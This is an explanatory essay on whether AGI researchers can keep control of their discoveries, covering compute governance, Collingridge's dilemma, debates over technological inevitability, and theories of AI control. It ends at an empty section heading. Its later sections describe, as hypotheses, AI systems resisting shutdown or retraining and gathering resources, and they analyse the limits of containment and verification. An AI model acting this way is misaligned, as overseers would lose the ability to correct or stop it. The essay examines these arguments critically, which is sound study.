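# Can researchers keep control of discoveries that advance artificial general intelligence?

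## What it means to keep control of a discovery

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers inside and outside them keep making discoveries that bring it closer. Controlling such a discovery means deciding who uses it and how, and being able to change or stop that use later.

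Scientists in many fields have worried about losing control of their discoveries. The worry is sharper in AI because researchers build the things they study, and other people can download and use them. Shevlane describes this difference in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. An AI researcher who uploads a trained model with a paper gives readers the model itself, whereas a zoologist who publishes photographs of a new beetle gives them only the photographs.

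### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The organisation that trains it, called its developer, needs ideas, data, skilled people and a great deal of compute, which is the computing power used to train or run a model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. Staff first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed it to a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts those strengths, and over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network learns general patterns. The numbers that record the strengths are called the model's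 weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Post-training then refines the model with worked examples, or with rewards for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Finally, the developer combines the model with a chat window, content filters and other software, and lets people use it.

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate, and the final training run is only a small part of what a company spends on research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. An algorithmic insight, an idea that lets developers get more capability from the same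 compute or data, is worth a lot to a competitor because it lets them skip much of the work of finding out what works.

Ideas, code and weights are all information, so they are easy to copy. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, which take up roughly 700 gigabytes according to Our World in Data, and an ordinary hard drive can hold that much. Chips can't be copied this way, and they are expensive. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

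*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) turns this contrast into ratings of how easily an outsider can detect each ingredient, how easily its holder can exclude others from it, how precisely it can be measured, and how few suppliers it has.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Measurable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
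| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are judgements from early 2024, but the basic contrast has lasted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats compute as the input that regulators can find, count and withhold, though it criticises many policies for assuming, without demonstrating, that the technical means to do so exist. However, developers have learned to spread training across several sites, which makes it harder to detect. Running a finished model also takes far less hardware than training one, perhaps a few dozen chips for a single copy by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, so hardware becomes a much smaller barrier once others have the weights.

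### Four objects of control

"The discovery" can mean the idea, the artefact (code and weights), the running system, or the consequences. People who argue about control often mean different ones. To tell them apart, suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a training method that gets the same results with half the compute.

Suppose a researcher discovers a training method that can be described in a few pages. If the researcher presents it at a conference, it "belongs to the literature", in Shevlane's phrase. The researcher can insist on a citation but has no right to stop anyone from using the method. Patents offer more control, but AI researchers seldom seek them. The researcher's company could instead keep the method secret. It would still lose control if a colleague changed jobs, a rival group tried something similar, and three competitors were training with the method within a year.

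A developer that loses exclusive use of a method still has the model it trained with that method. The weights are on its own servers, and competitors have had to pay for their own training runs. Keeping that advantage depends on security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but also found that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers. Some of a model's value can also leak more slowly, without a break-in, through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples.

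The running system is the model answering customers or carrying out tasks. As long as every copy runs on machines that the company owns or rents, its staff can filter requests, close an account, replace the model or switch it off. They can't do any of this to the competitors' systems, even though those systems use the same idea. If the company had released an open-weight model, which anyone may download, it would have given up this power over its own system too, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The company can also lose control of the running system while the idea and the weights are both still secret. People who fear "loss of control" have this in mind: AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear way to regain it.

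Consequences are the hardest of the four to control, and they are easily overlooked. The cheaper method lets smaller firms build models they could not afford before, and banks, schools and fraudsters all find uses for them. The company can turn away its own customers, but it has no say over whom other firms serve. Courts, employers and regulators have some control over how the models are used, and they may keep it even after everyone has learned the method. For example, a legislature can still forbid the use of a widely known algorithm in parole hearings.

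### Who holds it

The answer also depends on whose control is meant. The researcher in the invented case lost most of hers when the method went into the company's files, because her employer now decides whether to publish, sell or shelve it. Researchers can still withhold their labour, which has little effect when one person does it but sometimes a large effect when many do. Sastry and colleagues recount that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US defence contract, after its employees protested.

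A company may control its model tightly while its home government barely knows the model exists. Before October 2023, by the same account, US officials typically learned of an advanced new model when its developer announced it. States have powers that companies lack, but they can use them more easily on objects than on ideas. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. In October 2022 it banned the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. Sastry and colleagues report serious doubts about how well the ban works, but officials could at least count chips and stop them at a border. If the ban succeeded, it would reduce the Chinese government's control.

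No single office could hold control on humanity's behalf, so for humanity, control means that people could still change course through the institutions they have. Humanity could lose this control even if every company kept its own. Five developers might each fully control their models, yet competition could lead them to an outcome none of them wanted. Others can also gain control when a developer gives it up. If a developer publishes its model's weights, a hospital that runs its own copy gains some control because patient records no longer have to leave the building.

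### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the general problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they can see the harms, but by then "control has become costly and slow". In Collingridge's example, a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or polluted cities. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that later change is so hard because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. People also resist change when their money and livelihoods are at stake. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that by the time the facts are known,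 groups with an interest in the technology's survival have formed around it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Capabilities change quickly but evidence of risk arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in the wrong rules, while one that waits may leave people unprotected.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can correct; he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. In such decisions, "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and putting it right costs little. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that in practice this meant keeping several technical options open, choosing many small units over a few huge ones, and avoiding large sunk costs. Collingridge also listed signs that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times,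 large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

Frontier AI shows every one of those signs. This complicates the case for governing compute, because the bulk and expense that make a data centre easy to find also give its owners a strong financial reason to keep it running. Collingridge was concerned mostly with whether people would be willing to switch a technology off, rather than whether they could. Competition makes this worse. Genus and Stirling highlight Collingridge's observation that rivals tend to concentrate on perfecting one path and stop looking at others. They also stress that by "social control" Collingridge meant giving a say to people usually left out of decisions about technology. On that reading, a company with an unbreakable hold on its own model would not count as a success.

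Croy identified a serious weakness in the remedy. Flexibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice to pick the most correctable path gives little guidance when it should matter most. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees, and that when people know little, they should pursue a variety of paths and make sure some are correctable.

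That objection seems right about budgets but weaker when applied to the particular choices AI researchers face. A developer need not forecast any harm to know that it can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot withdraw weights or a paper once they are published. It does need a forecast to decide how long to wait before publishing and how much to give up by waiting.

### Where the disagreement lies

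Much of the disagreement over AI risk is about what will happen. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and the method captures only the reasons people give aloud, but evidence can at least reduce disagreements of this kind.

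People hold five main views on whether researchers can keep control of their discoveries. Some think discoveries will be made and spread whatever any one researcher chooses, because others are close to making them too. Some think a capable enough system will escape its makers, however well they guard it. Many developers and policy researchers believe that limiting access to models, and to the chips used to train and run them, can keep control in responsible hands. Others conclude that researchers must slow down or give up some of the work. Some expect society to keep control through laws, institutions and habits that set the pace at which it adopts AI.

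They part on five questions of fact:

- How fast do ideas and capabilities pass from one developer to the rest?
- What does a developer achieve by withholding a model?
- How well do researchers foresee where their own work leads?
- What changes once AI systems do the research themselves?
- Have people ever managed to hold back a technology that others wanted, and under what conditions?

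## The view that discoveries arrive and spread whatever researchers choose

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, argued that nobody controls where technology goes. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they claim that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled the course of civilisation, at least roughly. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. On this view, AI systems that fully replace human workers are coming, and a researcher can only choose whether to hurry them along or wait for someone else to build them.

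### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. They call these dependencies the tech tree, and they think people discover it rather than design it. If so, several people should reach the next invention soon after it becomes possible, and history has many such cases. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. The telephone is a weaker example because, according to Next Big Idea Club's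 *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, one of Bell's biographers believes that Gray had heard rumours of Bell's plans.

Societies isolated from each other also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

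They think AI fits the pattern. From the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, they estimate that the compute needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 did not exist until about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues address two apparent counterexamples: nuclear power, which the United States nearly gave up, and human cloning, which the whole world has held back from. They argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job at a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test because those weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They accept cloning as an exception but give it little weight, because a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage and the technique has been feasible for only about a generation.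 They also cite failed attempts to restrict printing, industrial machinery and encryption.

These exceptions make the claim narrower than the image of the stream suggests. People cannot give up a technology that brings quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, though they may manage to delay it or regulate its use. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply from the same month, objects that nobody could refute this, because if people did give up a technology, the claim's defenders could say its advantages were never decisive. This is a fair objection to how the essay chooses its examples, but historians could test the claim by judging how large a technology's advantages looked at the time before they consider whether anyone gave it up.

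Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws a similar conclusion from present-day competition. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, its competitors would build it almost as soon. If every company in the democracies stopped, he adds, authoritarian states would continue, because the rewards are enormous and nobody can enforce a halt.

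Yet even then Amodei, who has since called for a slowdown, left more room for choice. He argued that democracies could deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully. That plan makes sense only if governments can change who gets powerful AI and when. It also follows from the simplicity of the recipe, because if the idea is easy but the hardware is hard to make, whoever controls the hardware can still affect the timing.

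### Merton's condition

The belief that discoveries come when their time comes is centuries old, and people keep rediscovering it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the American sociologist Robert Merton found parts of it in Francis Bacon. Merton called discoveries that several people make independently "multiples" and those that only one person makes "singletons". Barnett and colleagues quote his claim that multiples are the normal pattern in science and singletons the exceptions that need explaining. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, Merton also hypothesized that all discoveries are multiples in principle, including those that look like singletons.

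However, Merton attached a condition that Barnett and colleagues leave out. He held that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem. Nobody knows how large that number has to be, because historians can name the people who solved a problem but usually can't count those who tried and failed.

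Some research funders wanted to avoid duplication by paying for only one or a few projects on each problem. Merton warned that with so few people at work, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for some time. If a funder can delay a discovery by accident, researchers could presumably delay one on purpose, provided enough of them stayed away. Frontier AI easily has enough people at work today, because several rich companies are working on the same problems, but this depends on where people choose to put their money and effort.

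Merton also allowed for genius. He thought other scientists would eventually make the discoveries that a genius made, but that it would take a considerable number of them. He did not think that discoveries always spread, either. Scientists have published many findings that nobody noticed and that others later had to rediscover.

### How often other people find the same thing

Lists of famous discoveries that several people made independently show that multiple discovery is possible, but not how common it is. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the people who compiled these lists never tried to survey all ideas. The lists also cannot include inventions that nobody ever made, because these leave no patents or rival claimants.

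Researchers who looked at whole fields found much lower rates than the lists suggest. Clancy calculates from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics that a scientist had about a 2.5% chance of being beaten to a result on any given project. In structural biology, where scientists deposit almost every protein structure in one database, separate teams independently worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of US patents.

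Clancy uses rates like these to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an idea if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance that someone else publishes it in any one year is *p*, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. If *p* is 2% to 3%, that chance is 54% to 67%, so the idea would probably still be unpublished. If *p* is 10%, the chance falls to 12%.

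The higher rate probably fits important ideas better, because more people look for them. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley reports that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies found near-simultaneous invention in almost every case. Many people were already trying to build those technologies, which helps to reconcile his report with Clancy's numbers. Clancy concludes that the core of human knowledge would survive the loss of almost any one discoverer, but many of its less central parts would not.

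The ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people pursue them and a second discoverer may not appear for a long time. There is some evidence of this from the Cold War, when Soviet and American mathematicians worked partly in isolation from each other. Clancy retells how Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a great deal of work on similar problems.

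This matters for AI because its research includes both widely pursued and neglected ideas. Every developer can see the value of training a larger model or making training cheaper, and many people would pursue those goals if any one researcher quit. Far fewer people would be ready to take over work on a strange result in a neglected part of the field.

Inventors have become quicker to seize opportunities. The blog (Roughly) Daily excerpts an analysis that compares the date of each major invention with the date when it became straightforward to make. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters came within 10 years of becoming straightforward, and all came within 50. Of the 30 inventions in the full set that took more than a century, 29 date from before 1900. The two-year gap before GPT-4 is short even by recent standards, but a quick invention in this analysis can still be ten years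 late, long enough for a government to write laws and build an agency to enforce them.

A more basic limit of the GPT-4 estimate is that the supply of chips determined only how early anyone could have trained such a model, not how late it might have come if OpenAI had chosen to work on something else.

### Eventually, or now and in this form

Most of the historical evidence supports the claim that someone will invent a given technology eventually, and this is probably true of a technology as valuable as AGI, if AGI is possible at all. But people who deny that researchers have any control need the much stronger claim that, whatever researchers choose, someone will invent it now, in this form, and people will use it in this way.

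Drago disputes the claim that a discovery will spread once it has been made. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. But the Aztecs put wheels on toys and did not use them for transport, and the Incas carried goods on llamas. Some historians blame a lack of animals that could pull carts, but Drago replies that people could still have pushed handcarts. Either way, the Aztecs had the idea of the wheel and went without carts for centuries.

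That example is less helpful for AI than it looks, because rivalry drives the process that Barnett and colleagues describe. The Aztecs had no neighbours with carts to compete against, while AI companies watch each other constantly.

Energy is a better case for Drago. Barnett and colleagues say that countries could do without nuclear power because they had substitutes. Drago points out that people sometimes create those substitutes. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments and investors funded them until they could. Drago, a co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, wants developers to do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Researchers call this approach differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones.

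Barnett and colleagues expect such tools to lose out eventually, because a person using a tool must be present for each job, whereas a company could send a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago admits that the alternative is speculative. Both sides are forecasting costs, and the history of the telephone is not evidence for either forecast.

Even when nobody can prevent an invention, its use can depend on the choices of very few people. Nuclear weapons are the essay's best example of a technology that nobody could prevent. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

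Other critics of the essay take such moments as evidence against inevitability in general, since small events can send history down very different paths. This is a good objection to claims to know when an invention will appear or what people will do with it. It goes too far as an argument that a useful invention might never appear, because a different path may still lead to it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

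For an individual researcher, the whole view often comes down to this one sentence. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. If I do not make this discovery, someone else will.
2. They will make it at about the same time and in the same form, and people will use it in the same way.
3. I have a reason to hold back only if holding back changes the outcome.
4. Therefore I have no reason to hold back.

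The conclusion follows from the premises. The research on multiples is good evidence that someone else will make the discovery, as long as many people can see and want the goal. It is much weaker evidence that nothing else will change.

Drago doubts that AI researchers are so easy to replace. Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, and reportedly had to add another 500 million before he accepted. Companies do not pay such sums for people they can easily replace. But the price mostly reflects what he was worth to Meta, and a company in a race might pay a billion dollars to get a result a few months before its competitors, even if it were certain that they would all get there. The offer is therefore fairly good evidence that one person can affect when a discovery comes and who has it first, but weak evidence that the field would have missed it without him.

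When a researcher turns down a job, the company hires its next choice, who is probably slightly worse at the job and who leaves other work behind. The field therefore loses some output, though less than one researcher's.

Drago also rejects the idea that only the outcome counts, and considers blaming the incentives the same excuse as "just following orders." Many people reason this way outside AI. For example, few would forgive someone for buying stolen goods because another buyer was waiting. Anyone who agrees with Drago on this can accept everything Barnett and colleagues say about history and still refuse to take part.

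Finally, Drago accuses Mechanize of inconsistency because its essay calls full automation inevitable, yet ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The founders have an answer, which is that they believe their work will make the inevitable happen sooner. But then the timing depends on what people do. If an engineer could bring full automation forward by three months by joining the company, declining to join would delay it by about as long. Barnett and colleagues think sooner is better, mainly because they expect medical cures and great wealth. They need to defend that belief separately, because showing that automation is inevitable doesn't show that it should come sooner.

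### What a three-month delay is worth

Suppose a team could finish a powerful new AI system on 1 March, but if it abandoned the project, a rival would finish an equivalent system on 1 June.

A gap of three months implies very close competition. If rivals find results at a constant rate, an average wait of three months means about a 98% chance that one of them succeeds within a year. Clancy's figure of 10% a year for an important paper would mean an average wait of about ten years. The three-month example is therefore unusually favourable to the claim that abstaining is pointless.

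If nobody uses the extra three months, the same events happen later. The world avoids three months of any harm the system does and loses three months of its benefits. For an ordinary product whose benefits outweigh its harms, the delay is a net loss.

The calculation changes if people can use the time to make the system safer. Suppose that releasing it on 1 March carries a 5% risk of disaster, and that each extra month of safety research cuts the risk by a tenth. By 1 June the risk is 5% × 0.9³, or about 3.6%, which is about 1.4 percentage points lower. Suppose also that the system would lead to treatments that save 10,000 lives a month, so the three-month delay would mean 30,000 more deaths. The delay is worthwhile if the disaster would kill more than about 2.2 million people, because the expected number of deaths it prevents is then greater than 30,000.

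The example so far assumes that the rival is as careful as the first team. If a less careful rival's system would have carried an 8% risk in March, the same three months of safety research would reduce that only to about 5.8%. This is higher than the 5% risk the first team would have run by going ahead, so the first team's restraint would have made the world less safe. With these numbers, the team should hold back on safety grounds only if the rival's March risk would have been below about 6.9%. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would carry on alone follows the same reasoning. The argument is serious but also convenient, because any team can believe that its rivals are less careful than it is.

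The value of the delay also depends on whether safety researchers have something to study in the meantime. If they can make progress only by examining the finished system, three months without it may reduce the risk very little. The team also can't easily repeat the delay, because once the rival is in the lead, holding back again has no effect unless the rival does the same.

If both teams stop, the discovery is delayed until the third-fastest group makes it, which might take another year. Each team's restraint achieves more when others join in, which the argument that "someone else will" overlooks. Each of five leading developers could truthfully say that the other four would continue, but this does not excuse the five as a group.

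Some critics of the Mechanize essay build on this point, arguing that Barnett and colleagues treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent, although people can build institutions and tools that improve it. A better-coordinated civilisation, they say, could choose which technologies to develop. Sceptics reply that a change on that scale could take a century or more, and that AI will be developed sooner.

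Amodei's objection is more practical. He sees no way to persuade authoritarian governments to stop when nobody can enforce a deal. The strength of this objection depends on how well governments can check one another's data centres, and inspectors may be able to improve those checks much sooner than anyone reforms civilisation.

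## The view that a capable enough system escapes its makers

Winning a race to build AI is worth little if the winner can't control what it built. Some researchers think nobody could control a capable enough system, even if its methods and weights stayed secret.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that only what people put into a machine comes out of it, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that scored positions by weighting features such as pieces lost and gained, and from time to time recalculated the weights to fit the record of games won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

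Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine, but a fast machine could finish its work long before they did. He compared its operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he no longer senses the position of his body. An operator may likewise have a working off-switch but not know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire".

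Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned in this way, published a refutation the same year. In a passage that Pessimists Archive quotes, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and that it has no will. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, gives more of Samuel's reasoning. He said that the program beat him only because it did in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected programs to rewrite their own rules one day and even to design better machines, but people would have to show them how, which would require people to understand more than the machines did. He allowed that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he thought anyone's chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack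 on the same night.

Today's frontier models are closer to Samuel's exception than to his rule. They are far from copies of the brain, but they are neural networks, and their developers do not write out the steps they should follow. Developers have built very capable systems without first understanding how they reach their answers, which Samuel thought impossible. His remark about speed also supports Wiener's argument, because nobody can check an analysis in time if it would take a person years.

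Samuel's doubt about machines having a will has held up better. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had seen the danger in human stupidity, not in an independent will in machines, because computers were far simpler than brains. Samuel admitted that this gap had since narrowed a great deal, but he still thought the conclusion correct and called Wiener's later warnings "almost paranoid". He offered little new support for it beyond the good that computers had done so far.

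### Why a system might resist being stopped

Wiener also argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and that nobody can have both completely. The comparison assumes that a machine would resent its position as a person would. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, makes a case that does not depend on a machine having human feelings. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant system's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A system can do more towards its goal if it still exists next year and still has that goal. It is therefore more likely to achieve its goal if it avoids being switched off or altered.

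Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts this more briefly in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he blames how researchers have defined the field. They build a machine, give it a fixed objective and leave it to find the best means of achieving it. If the machine is capable enough, Russell expects those means to include gathering resources and defending itself against interference.

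Put together, the argument from Wiener to Russell has these steps:

1. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods, and do so better than people can.
2. Some of those systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
3. For most goals, switching a system off or altering it makes success less likely, so the system has a reason to prevent both.
4. Some systems will act on that reason.
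5. People will be unable to contain or correct those systems in time.
6. Therefore people will lose control of them.

Critics contest almost every premise of this argument, some more than others. In a draft on instrumental convergence, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks why an intelligent system needs desires at all, when it might manage someone's finances without wanting anything. Samuel made the same point. But the argument requires only a system that keeps choosing whatever brings some outcome closer, and developers are working hard to build agents that complete long tasks.

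The premise about wrong goals needs more support than the orthogonality thesis gives it. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom notes that it leaves open how hard it would be to give a system goals that respect people. Gallow adds that a system trained for a task is more likely to end up with the goal of doing that task than with a random one. Russell answers that the task itself is usually a poor statement of what people want. For example, a social media company sets an algorithm to maximise clicks, and the algorithm learns to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell is surely right that people seldom specify an objective completely, but it is much less clear how far a small error in the objective would lead a system to act against people.

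Hardly anyone denies that survival is useful for most goals, but Bostrom lists exceptions. Software can copy itself, so a system might accept losing one copy if others kept pursuing the same goal. A system might also change its own goals to win the trust of possible partners.

Gallow's main objection is that having a reason to do something doesn't mean an agent will do it. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. Likewise, a system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to gather resources. To test the idea more generally, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to favour. He finds biases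 towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources.

He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. That seems right, but his results are less reassuring about control. Developers keep control partly by retraining a system that behaves badly, and a bias towards keeping its present desires is a bias against being retrained. However, the biases are slight, and he derives them by assuming random desires, which no developer would try to produce.

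### A machine that accepts the off-switch

Russell thinks developers can avoid the problem by never giving a machine a fixed objective. Its only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and it should start out uncertain what those are. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows in a simple model why this might work. A robot does not know the value, *U*, that an action would have for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, proposing the action is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero, which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off.

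Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 7 on average, because the person will stop the action if it is bad. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even without a separate rule requiring it to obey.

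People make mistakes, however. If the person judges correctly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 13*q* − 6, and the robot should wait only if *q* is above about 54%. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 8.5, and the robot should wait only if the person is right more than about 90% of the time. A robot that is completely certain has nothing to gain by waiting and loses whenever the person errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

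So the remedy depends on the machine staying uncertain about people's preferences for as long as they need to correct it. A machine that learns from human behaviour should become less uncertain over time, which is dangerous only if it has learned the wrong preferences. Russell presents the approach as a research programme with many open problems, including what a machine should do when its actions affect several people and how to stop it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

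### What the halting problem rules out

Some researchers think no design could work, because controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects arguments for this from several fields, including one about what control would mean. A system that takes every order literally is unsafe, and it can't obey the order "Disobey me". A system that interprets orders sensibly is safer, but the more room it has for interpretation, the less its developer decides. Employers face the same trade-off whenever they delegate work, but they usually keep enough control to change the instructions or dismiss the employee.

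*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) presents the best-known mathematical argument. It relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever.

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether a program could instead check if other programs will harm people. If a perfect checker existed, it could be used to find out whether any program *T* halts on any input *I*. Someone would write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when *T* halts, so checking it for harm would show whether *T* halts. Turing showed that no program can determine this for every program and input, so a perfect checker cannot exist. The result resembles Rice's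 theorem of 1953, which rules out a perfect checker for any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces a proof of Rice's theorem that works in much the same way.

Yampolskiy himself notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer about every program, but still allows proofs about individual programs. For example, we can tell that a program which prints "hello" and stops will halt, despite Turing's result.

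A developer could also manage with a checker that doesn't always give an answer. It would return either "safe" or "can't tell", never return "safe" wrongly, and return "can't tell" for many programs that are in fact harmless. The developer would then run only the programs that pass. No theorem forbids such a checker, and engineers already use formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification, in areas such as train scheduling. The argument also applies as much to word processors as to superintelligence, since no method can check every possible word processor either. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) goes further and disputes whether Rice's theorem applies in general to traits such as being contained.

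In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the impossibility result and argue that developers should build systems from parts and operations already proved safe, instead of trying to certify whatever system they have trained. An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation because it performs a fixed number of steps, so a second program could judge each output and replace any bad one with a harmless default. If a developer runs the network in a loop as an agent, the loop may never end, but a limit on the number of steps fixes that.

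This design shows that provably safe systems can exist, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves the hardest part undone. Someone must still write the program that judges the outputs, and there is no definition of harm precise enough for a proof about the real world. Checking every input in advance is also impossible in practice, because an input of only 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a short sentence, can take about 10³⁰¹ different values.

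Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to verification and replied that it works only for restricted programs with restricted inputs. People want a superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and poverty, they argue, and these require it to take in the state of the whole world. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering rather than a theorem. It does fit today's frontier models, which developers train instead of assembling from proven parts, and which nobody can prove safe. Developers therefore have to depend on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, and how far these can be trusted is an empirical question.

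### The evidence so far

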